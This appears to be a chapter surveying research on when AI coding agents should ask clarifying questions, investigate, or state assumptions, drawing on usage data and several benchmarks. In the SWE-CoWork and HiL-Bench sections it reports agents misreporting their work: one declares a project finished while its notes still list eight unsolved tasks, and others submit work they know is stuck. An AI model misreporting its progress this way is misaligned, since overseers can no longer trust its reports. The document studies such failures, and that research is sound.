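An agent can end its turn with a question, but many products offer more structured ways to consult the user. With a question tool, the agent asks through a tool call, often with a few suggested answers, and waits for the reply. In a plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes a plan, and changes nothing until the user approves. A permission prompt asks the user to allow a particular action. According to the *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, Claude Code needs permission to run commands, edit files and read files outside the folder where it started.

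Permission prompts are a poor substitute for clarifying questions. If the agent asks "May I run merge_customers.py?", the user can approve without learning that the script matches customers by e-mail address. A plan is more likely to expose the assumption if the agent writes "merge all records with the same e-mail address" rather than just "merge duplicates". Before anything changes, the user can compare a good plan with what they had in mind, as with the draft merge lists.

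These features also make the figures on asking harder to interpret, because an agent in plan mode has to stop and present its plan whether or not it is unsure. Anthropic lists plan mode among the features that might affect Claude's behaviour, and plan mode could account for some of the stops where Claude offered a choice of approaches.

Many users turn off permission prompts and let the agent act with full automatic approval. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran this way, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, so Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. An agent with automatic approval can still ask what a request means, and a user who no longer wants to approve every file edit may still want to hear about the couple who share one e-mail account.

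### When nobody is there to answer

The median Claude Code turn lasts around 45 seconds, so the user is often still nearby when the agent asks a question. But the longest turns have grown, with the 99.9th percentile rising from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. Other agents run with no user present because a schedule or another program starts them.

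An unattended agent can still ask, but the work may wait hours for an answer, so a hedged action such as drafting both merge lists is often better. The agent can usually complete the parts that don't depend on the answer and prepare the rest for review before it takes effect. For example, a coding agent can put its changes in a separate copy of the code and the open question at the top of its final message. The agent should stop before any irreversible step that depends on the answer. The bill-paying agent in the Model Spec could hold the one payment with changed bank details and still pay the other bills.

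In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The measured share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, the agent asks most often on the hardest tasks, but across the API, a person is least likely to be involved in those tasks. Some agents that appeared to work without a person may have had a human reviewer later in the process whom Anthropic could not see.

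About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, although some may have been tests with no real effects. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic could examine API calls only one at a time, and a merge that looks reversible by itself may not be once billing has run.

### Agents outside software

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, so the study has no comparable figure for how often agents in those fields ask questions.

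It does include Claude's estimates of autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Calls that sent meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. This is roughly desirable, since agents had more independence where errors matter less. But Anthropic picked these groups as examples of high autonomy or high risk, so they don't establish a general pattern. Calls that traded cryptocurrency without supervision scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

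The results from Claude Code may not carry over to other work. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare software before they release it, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. When output is harder to check, there is less reason for an agent to guess and state its assumption, because that approach relies on the user catching wrong guesses. Other things being equal, an agent that drafts contracts should probably ask more readily than one that writes code.

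### SWE-chat, a public record of coding sessions

Outside researchers can't inspect Anthropic's sessions, but they can read those in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real work with coding agents. The sessions come from public GitHub projects whose developers agreed to let a tool from Entire.io log what they and their agents did. The logs include the user's messages and the agent's replies and tool calls, so researchers can see what an agent asked, what the user answered and what the agent did next. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, and more than 6,600 of the sessions include the model's reasoning.

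Researchers have used SWE-chat to study, among other things, what users leave out of their requests and when agents report their work falsely. Their findings don't always describe the same sessions, because researchers have often worked with smaller snapshots of the data. *RealSWE* (2026) started from 5,851 sessions with agents including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 sessions from January to April 2026 with 14,789 from another source.

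The dataset covers only coding by developers who chose to publish their logs. *SWE-chat* describes them as early adopters who may not represent other users. They may be better than most people at writing instructions for an agent, so the dataset may understate how much ordinary users leave out of their requests.

Even so, uncertainty is hard to spot in their requests. *RealSWE* kept only the first request from each session and, after filtering, analysed the wording of 718. The most common style was casual, imperative and confident. "Remove the duplicate customers" fits this style, and its tone wouldn't lead an agent to suspect that the user had never decided what counted as a duplicate.

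## Do agents notice what is missing and ask about it?

Usage data show how often Claude Code stops to ask, but not how often it should have asked. To measure this, researchers take tasks with complete instructions, remove some of the information, and keep it as an answer key. A simulated user (a model or program standing in for a person) then answers the agent's questions.

These tests measure whether an agent notices the gap, asks a question that closes it, and uses the answer. An agent told to "remove the duplicate customers" may not notice that "duplicate" has two meanings. It may notice, but ask only whether it should be careful. Or it may learn that couples who share an e-mail address are separate customers, and then write a merge script that combines them anyway.

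### An early test of the three skills

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested each skill separately. They took 500 real software issues, such as bug reports, and had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each. An agent received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and access to a simulated user who had the full issue.

To see how well agents use answers, the researchers required them to ask. All six models fixed more issues with answers than without, and the largest relative gain was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

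Agents were much worse at noticing that they needed to ask. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the vague summaries, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked nothing about 81%. A prompt saying that questions were critical to success cut Sonnet 4's misses to 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. With the same prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts that made questions optional, although it fixes fully described issues about as well as Sonnet 4. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so in some of the misses the agent may have asked later.

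The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 got almost as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know. Getting information was not enough to fix an issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained nearly the same amount, but Sonnet fixed 40% of the issues and Haiku 27%.

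These gaps should have been fairly easy to spot, because GPT-4o removed error messages and code more aggressively than people do when they write vague issues. An agent that misses such gaps will probably miss subtler ones too.

### Short programming problems

Among the six models tested in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), strong coders were not reliably good at asking clarifying questions. The researchers created 419 ambiguous programming exercises by deleting one to three details from complete ones, and for each detail they wrote a question that would recover it. Extra reasoning improved the models' code but barely helped them find ambiguities, and they got much worse at clarifying as the number of missing details rose.

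One score rewards finding gaps early. A question that uncovers a new gap at turn i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the best total possible in the turns used. If an exercise has one gap and the agent finds it with its third question, the score is 0.5. But an agent that finds one of three gaps with its first question and then stops scores a perfect 1, because the comparison covers only the turns it used. A second score penalises stopping too early or too late, so readers need both.

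*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made 2,250 ambiguous versions of 750 exercises by removing the goal, removing technical details or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The best of eleven coding models, GPT5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing technical details in its first message and had clarified 95% by the end of the conversation. It needed an average of 1.5 turns per detail, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. This average excludes details the agent never clarified, so a model that asks only about the obvious ones can still get a low average.

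In exercises this short, the agent sees the whole problem before it starts, but in longer tasks it may not be able to tell that something is missing until it is already working.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks of this kind for *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Half are software changes, and half are questions about a database that the agent answers by writing an SQL query. Each task has three to five gaps, called blockers. Of these blockers, 42% are missing facts that the agent needs, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Another 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California that names schools in the south.

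Agents usually have to start a task before they can find the gaps in the request. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the request. An agent may not notice that the word "duplicate" is ambiguous, for example, until it finds a couple who share an e-mail address.

The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. Behind the tool, a language model compares each question with the list of registered gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

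The benchmark scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the questions that target a registered gap, and recall is the share of registered gaps that the questions close.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and close one gap each. Recall is 80% and precision is 8%, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

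The table shows the results. Success means that at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Success with full information | Success with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
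| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The paper's text gives the best scores with ask_human as 38% and 12%, but its table and the benchmark's website support 39% and 9%.

Success rates fall so far partly because an agent has to close every gap to complete a task. Suppose an agent closes each gap with probability 0.61, independently of the others. It will then close all four gaps in a typical database task 0.61⁴, or 14%, of the time. Over three attempts, its chance of at least one success is 36%, close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Raising recall from 0.61 to 0.9 would increase that chance to 96%. A moderate improvement in noticing gaps can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks completed.

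The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions, but more than half of their questions were relevant, so their main weakness was noticing that information was missing. Gemini found more of the gaps in the database tasks but asked broader, less relevant questions. Claude did best on the database tasks but had the lowest precision on the software tasks.

Claude's failures also show that an agent can notice a problem without asking about it. Trinh and colleagues sorted the failures into three categories. In 45% of those in the "alignment" category, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

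All four models closed fewer than 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. The researchers attribute this to the models knowing many common programming patterns, which they use to fill gaps with plausible defaults. Models can more easily recognise that a definition specific to one company's database is missing.

### What the simulated user leaves out

A simulated user who answers only registered questions makes the test repeatable, but sensible questions outside the list count as irrelevant. If an agent asked whether to keep a copy of the customer records before merging them, its precision would fall, even though most real users would be glad it had asked.

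Every gap in HiL-Bench also has exactly one correct answer, and the simulated user always has it. Real users may be undecided about what they want, give a wrong answer or change their minds, and they cannot fill some gaps.

The simulated user doesn't get tired or take hours to reply. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but five relevant questions score the same whether the agent asks them in one message or interrupts the user five times over an afternoon. It also gives no credit to an agent that states its assumption so that the user can correct it. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether agents detect important gaps than of how pleasant or efficient they would be to work with.

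### Newer models and everyday products

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77% and Grok 4.7 with 76%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% and Gemini 4 Argon 62%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38% and GPT-5.3 Codex 4%.

The ranking appears to combine database and software tasks and count success in at least one of three attempts. It isn't directly comparable with the paper, because older text on the same page gives Claude Opus 4.6 a combined score of 24%. By the same arithmetic as before, a score of 80% would mean closing about 80% of the gaps, or somewhat more if other mistakes caused some of the failures. Part of the rise may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public and training on Ask-F1 can improve the skill.

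The leaderboard's prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't find something out. Commercial products don't always encourage this. A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), ran HiL-Bench tasks in several coding products with their normal settings. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 7% of tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on 3%. Both products have a question tool, but the agents rarely used it. Some products also discourage questions once the agent has started making changes.

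When the researchers then added the ask_human tool and detailed instructions about asking, Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. An instruction that it "MUST ask" raised Codex from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. That rule suits HiL-Bench because its designers kept the answers out of the code. In ordinary work, it would make the agent ask people for facts it could have looked up.

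### Whole projects

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer work, using 100 tasks based on software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software without further contact. It succeeded only if the software passed every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

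Two smaller models also attempted the tasks with no client, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | No client | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions recovered more than half of what the missing information had cost. The remaining failures with complete requirements had nothing to do with asking.

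SWE-Clar also found that agents had much more trouble working out what to ask than understanding the replies. After the conversation with the client, a separate copy of the agent answered questions about what the client wanted, so the researchers could compare what the agent had heard, what it could explain and what it built. By the time the nine models stopped asking questions, the client had fully explained, on average, 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. Once the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time and incompletely another 2% to 15%.

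Agents can succeed without being told everything, because they also learn from the supplied files, get partial answers and sometimes guess correctly. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements.

Models sometimes explained a requirement correctly but wrote software that failed its tests. This happened with 6% to 8% of all requirements for each model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce empty results. But its program first converted any input into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared.

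SWE-Clar doesn't measure whether agents would have asked unprompted, because its prompt told them to clarify important details. A supervising model sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 draft replies, and just over half of those were wrong, about 7% of all drafts. Benchmarks without such a check may sometimes mark an agent down for a simulated user's bad answer.

### When an answer is still useful

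An answer is worth less once the agent has acted on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here VOI(0) is the value of the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If three-quarters of an agent's actions depended on a guess, the answer keeps at most a quarter of its original value.

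To measure the decline, the researchers removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points, whether or not the agent would have asked, across 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs. The figures below show how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means that the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and "input" means that it didn't know which data to use. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains software repairs.

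| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Gulati and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run. On MCP-Atlas, such an answer still provided a quarter of its full benefit at 30% of the run and a tenth at 50%. They also conclude that an answer about inputs keeps some value until about halfway, and on MCP-Atlas it provided about an eighth of its full benefit at both points. These runs lasted only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action.

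On SWE-Bench Pro, answers were still useful when they arrived 90% of the way through the run. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code, while other actions are harder to undo. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. For the customer database, the important point is probably the merge, not any percentage of the run.

On their own, agents tended to ask late. In 100 sessions per model on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with the first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

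SWE-Clar provides stronger evidence for asking before building. When Li and colleagues let the two smaller models mix questions with coding, the success rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. They suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers.

This need not conflict with HiL-Bench, where agents found few gaps until they started work. The SWE-Clar agents could inspect the project files before asking, while the HiL-Bench agent that found only 11% of the gaps could inspect nothing. Both results are compatible with inspecting what is available first, then asking, and only then making changes that depend on the answers. If a new gap appears later, the agent should still ask about it before continuing.

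### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the next step

A single confidence figure doesn't show whether an agent is unsure about the request or about its next step. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asks the agent for two numbers at every step. The first, request uncertainty, runs from 0, when the goal is fully specified, to 1, when critical details are missing. The second, action confidence, is how confident the agent is that its next action will move the task forward. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

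An agent asked to "remove the duplicate customers" might report a request uncertainty of 0.5 and an action confidence of 0.9, because merging by e-mail address is easy but may not be what the user wants. If it reported only the 0.9, the user would not know that it was unsure what they meant.

Matsnev tested the two-number method with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. In the comparison methods, agents reported a single confidence figure, and one of these methods also kept earlier figures in the agent's history. An F1 score measured how well agents asked about the incomplete requests without asking about the complete ones. On the household tasks, reporting two numbers raised this score by 73% over the single-figure method without the history and by 36% over the one with it.

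The improvement depended on the model, and a separate field for doubt doesn't help if the model enters zero in it. In the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete requests, while GPT-5.1 asked about only 11%.

The extra reporting may also have made agents slightly worse at their tasks. Average success was 28.6% with the basic method, 27.8% with a history of confidence figures and 27.0% with two numbers. Each average covers roughly 2,500 runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. The drop was larger on a set of realistic website tasks, from 32.1% to 19.2%. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was clear but little about what to do next. Asking for the assessment only at the start and before important actions might reduce this problem, though Matsnev didn't test that.

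### Keeping only questions that would change the result

An agent can also test a question before putting it to the user. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, from the same group as ClarifyCodeBench, do this for programming tasks, in four steps:

1. The agent lists many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's behaviour and questions that the request already answers. To discard a question as already answered, it has to quote the relevant text.
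3. It writes three programs for each of the two answers and runs all six on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on at least one input. A group's result counts only if at least two of its three programs agree, which reduces the effect of ordinary bugs.
4. It puts the remaining questions to the user one at a time, up to five, and drops any that earlier answers have settled.

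For the customer database, the agent could write a merge script for each of the two meanings of "duplicate" and run both on a copy of some records. If the scripts merge different records, the question matters. But if the sample contains no couple with a shared e-mail address and nobody who signed up twice, the scripts will produce the same result and the agent will wrongly drop the question.

The third step is a rough version of the value-of-information calculation, in which an answer has no value if it wouldn't change what the agent does. CONTRA checks whether the answer would change the program, but not whether the user would care about the difference. A question about the wording of an error message could pass as easily as one about whose orders to combine.

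Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench with four models. On average, agents that decided for themselves whether to ask found 19% of the important questions, and 42% of the questions they asked were important. With CONTRA, agents found 38%, and 45% of their questions were important. Other methods had a sharper tradeoff between the two measures. For example, ClarifyGPT, which asks when several programs written from the same request behave differently, found 28% of the important questions, but only 17% of its questions were important. Bugs can also make the programs behave differently, even when the request is clear.

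Even with CONTRA, agents missed more than 60% of the important questions. The first step found most of them, but later filters removed some, and the agents stopped before asking others. The method also requires extra computation and a task that the agent can safely run several times. It checks only the request and the conversation for existing answers, so the agent could still ask for something that it would have found in the company's files.

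## When should an agent investigate instead of asking?

An agent on HiL-Bench has to ask, because only the simulated user has the missing answers. In ordinary work, the answer is often in code, documents or logs that the agent can open. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence about what the user needs, not as a full description of the job. The instruction reflects the user's understanding of the task, which may be incomplete or wrong.

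### The payment example

In Liu and colleagues' main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The logs show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually already paid and only the response got lost, so a module that pays again will charge many customers twice. This risk isn't apparent from the request, but an agent that reads the logs first can make the module look for an existing charge before it retries.

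A clarifying question might not have revealed the problem, because the user didn't know about the lost responses either. If the agent had asked whether to retry every payment that timed out, the user would probably have said yes.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements:

- The stated requirements are what the instruction asks for, here a module that retries payments.
- The true requirements are what the finished work has to satisfy, which includes charging for each order exactly once.
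- The inferred requirements are the agent's working estimate of the true ones, which it revises as it reads files and runs experiments.

If rᵢ(x) is 1 when the finished project x meets true requirement i and 0 when it doesn't, the outcome is

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

A single missed requirement makes the product zero, so a retry module that works smoothly but charges people twice has failed.

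The agent can find a missing requirement in the project before delivering the module, or it can deliver the module, wait for the user to notice the double charges, and then fix it. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome alignment" for the ability to meet all the true requirements while the instruction still covers only some of them. That ability depends on finding the missing requirements in the project before delivery.

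### How much could agents have inferred?

Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 coding sessions from SWE-chat, which averaged 17 user turns each. Annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary, and that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions before the user mentioned them.

For the second figure, the annotators counted any evidence that had appeared by then, including errors and results from the agent's own work, so an agent could not have foreseen as many as half of the additions before it started. The annotators also knew what the user later requested, and requirements look more obvious in hindsight.

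*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. An auditor reads only what the agent had seen and writes down up to three plausible next requests before reading the real one. The auditor also separates evidence for a general direction from evidence for the exact behaviour that the tests check. In the customer database, an agent might infer from old merge notes that staff worried about payment methods, but not which one to keep when two records disagree.

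Even at face value, the SWE-chat figure leaves 48% of the useful additions that no amount of investigation would have supplied.

### TiGanEval

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark that measures outcome alignment. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine learning experiments, and each task has five true requirements. The first instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can discover the rest from the code, past records or experiments. It can also question a simulated user, who knows only some of the requirements.

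The agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the simulated user describes one consequence, such as a double charge, but not the rule the work broke.

The experiment had three conditions. In the "literal" condition, the agent received the partial instruction and a prompt to do only what the instruction specified. In the "evidence" condition, it received the same instruction and a prompt to treat the user's messages as evidence and investigate the project. In the "full" condition, it received the evidence prompt and an instruction that stated all five requirements. The table shows results at the first submission for five of the eight frontier models.

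| Model | Requirements met: literal | Evidence | Full | Tasks completed: literal | Evidence | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32% | 49% | 89% | 3% | 11% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 26% | 42% | 84% | 0% | 3% | 61% |
| Kimi-K3 | 35% | 69% | 92% | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 48% | 69% | 94% | 11% | 28% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | 58% | 93% | 9% | 11% | 78% |

All eight models had task completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial instructions than with full ones. Compared with the literal prompt, the evidence prompt raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 percentage points. It raised the completion rate by only about 2 to 19 points, because missing one requirement out of five is enough to fail a task.

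The gain may also overstate how much the advice would help an ordinary agent. The literal prompt forbade agents from inferring extra requirements from the project, even when an experiment exposed a problem. Liu and colleagues did not test an agent given neither prompt, which would probably have inferred some requirements anyway. They also did not test any Claude or GPT-6 models, so the best current agents may do better.

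In one task, a manager wants a nightly check that compares a company's services with their approved settings. The manager says the check should ignore the order in which machines list those settings, but leaves four other requirements unstated. Past records show, for example, that a problem lasting several nights should remain a single log entry. Kimi-K3 worked out two of the unstated requirements from such records before its first submission. GPT-5.6-Luna's first submission met only the stated requirement, but its fourth met all five, after three complaints from the user. GPT-5.6-Sol never met more than two, and it twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

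When the simulated user reported a consequence of an unmet requirement, the frontier models met the requirement by the next submission 37% to 59% of the time. For example, a user might report that a program failed to close a connection, when the full rule is that the program must close it exactly once, whether the transfer finishes, fails or stops halfway. Overall, 40% of the reported requirements were still unmet two submissions later, but the same models met 84% of those when the instruction stated the rule. Users who know the rule should therefore state it along with the consequence.

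### More planning did not help

Liu and colleagues also tried a plan mode with three of the models. GPT-5.6-Luna met 46% of requirements, up from 42%, but completed no more tasks. Kimi-K3 fell from 69% to 55%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 66% to 55%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then followed an incomplete plan.

This is weaker evidence against the plan modes in commercial products, because nobody reviewed the plan before the agent carried it out. But a review wouldn't have helped in the payment example, since the user wouldn't have known to object to "retry every payment that times out".

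The failures suggest why extra time to investigate didn't help much. Liu and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of 100 failed attempts with partial instructions, drawn from all twelve models they tested.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25% |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but the agent didn't fix it | 21% |
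| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11% |
| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10% |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4% |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24% |

Small Qwen and Gemma models accounted for 14 of the 24 breakdowns. Agents failed more often because they overrode available evidence or didn't act on it than because they hadn't run the right test, which was rarely the main cause. An agent should therefore check its work against each of its findings before delivering it.

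### Where inference goes wrong

TiGanEval is designed to favour investigation. Human reviewers checked that the evidence in each project pointed to one required behaviour, and the simulated user tells the agent to look in the project when a question goes beyond what the user knows. HiL-Bench is designed to favour asking. Real projects contain both gaps that the files can fill and gaps that only a person can fill, and an agent doesn't know in advance which kind it faces.

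An agent can also infer too much. Some TiGanEval users propose a mistaken method, such as splitting database text at every comma when some of the values contain commas, and the agent has to use a different one to succeed. But real users sometimes mean exactly what they ask for, even when the request looks odd. The benchmark scores only the five requirements, so an agent that added an unwanted feature would lose no points unless the feature broke one of them.

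The payment logs are good evidence because they show whether the customer has already paid, which is a question of fact. How to define "duplicate" is a decision, and records of past decisions are weaker evidence of what the user wants now. If staff have always merged customers by e-mail address, the user may want the same again, or may be asking for a clean-up because that rule combined couples who share an account. The Model Spec's rule about inferred preferences doesn't help here, because the instruction doesn't define "duplicate".

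A small calculation shows how reliable the evidence has to be. In the database example, a right merge is worth 10, a wrong one −20, and a question subtracts 3, so asking straight away is worth 7. Suppose that searching the company's documents subtracts 0.5 and turns up a definition half the time. If the agent follows any definition it finds and otherwise asks, and the definitions are always right, its expected value is

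0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 = 8

Looking first is then better than asking first. But if a fraction e of the definitions are out of date, the value falls to 8 − 15e, which is below 7 once e exceeds about 7%. With these payoffs, an agent that finds an old definition should usually confirm it before merging. The search still helps because "Should I still match by e-mail address, as in the 2023 guide?" is easier to answer than an open question.

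### When the requirements are scattered among colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents in a simulated software company where some of the evidence is out of date or conflicting. Each of its 101 assignments starts with a brief handover note. The agent can consult documents, chats and 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what is needed. Some documents describe solutions that the company has rejected, and others contradict the chats, according to the Russian news report *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026). Colleagues may redirect a question or put off answering it.

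The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests of new functions but completed only eight and seven assignments, respectively. Completing an assignment is a strict standard for such large jobs. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average and that about six colleagues know the necessary requirements.

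When colleagues hold some of a task's requirements, agents that don't ask do badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned about 2% of the requirements they held. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the colleagues' requirements. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up, although Antipov notes that it still had hours left.

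But better questions would not have been enough. When Lei, Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests but completed no more assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 knew the requirement in 56% of the test failures that the researchers could trace to one. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 failed their tests. In one project, it declared the work finished while its notes still listed eight unsolved tasks.

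*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which favours clarifying requirements with the user, found that models working inside coding products such as Claude Code and Codex asked more effective questions than the same models did on their own, but wrote worse requirement documents. An agent needs to keep a written list of what it has learned from files or people, and check its work against that list.

The newest models seem to do better at some office work. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), agents work through a simulated nine-hour day with a company handbook, nine business systems and 15 colleagues, and have to infer some of their responsibilities. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days without missing a responsibility or taking a prohibited action, and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The tasks differ too much from SWE-CoWork's for a direct comparison,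 but the results suggest that SWE-CoWork's low completion rates do not apply to all delegated work.

### Look, ask, then state what remains

These results support a simple order of steps for an agent that can investigate safely.

1. **Look.** The agent reads the relevant documents and records and runs tests that change nothing. It searches for missing details and also for signs that the request would cause harm if carried out as written, like the charges in the payment logs. It notes how old each source is and who wrote it. It can stop when further reading is unlikely to change what it does.
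2. **Ask what only a person can settle.** This includes preferences, business decisions and conflicts between sources that the agent can't resolve. It also includes any finding that would lead the agent to depart from an explicit instruction. In the payment example, some customers may already have paid for orders that the shop recorded as failed. The logs can identify them, but someone at the company has to decide whether to send the goods or refund the money. If the answer doesn't come, the agent should follow up before it does anything that depends on it.
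3. **State the assumptions that remain.** Li and colleagues gave the coding agents in SWE-Clar a sensible rule for this stage: choose a reasonable option for details that nobody has specified, don't invent new mandatory rules, and honestly identify anything unfinished. After adding the retry module, the agent might write, "I assumed that a charge appears in the payment records within a minute. I have not tested this with a live payment."

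## Can training teach an agent when to ask?

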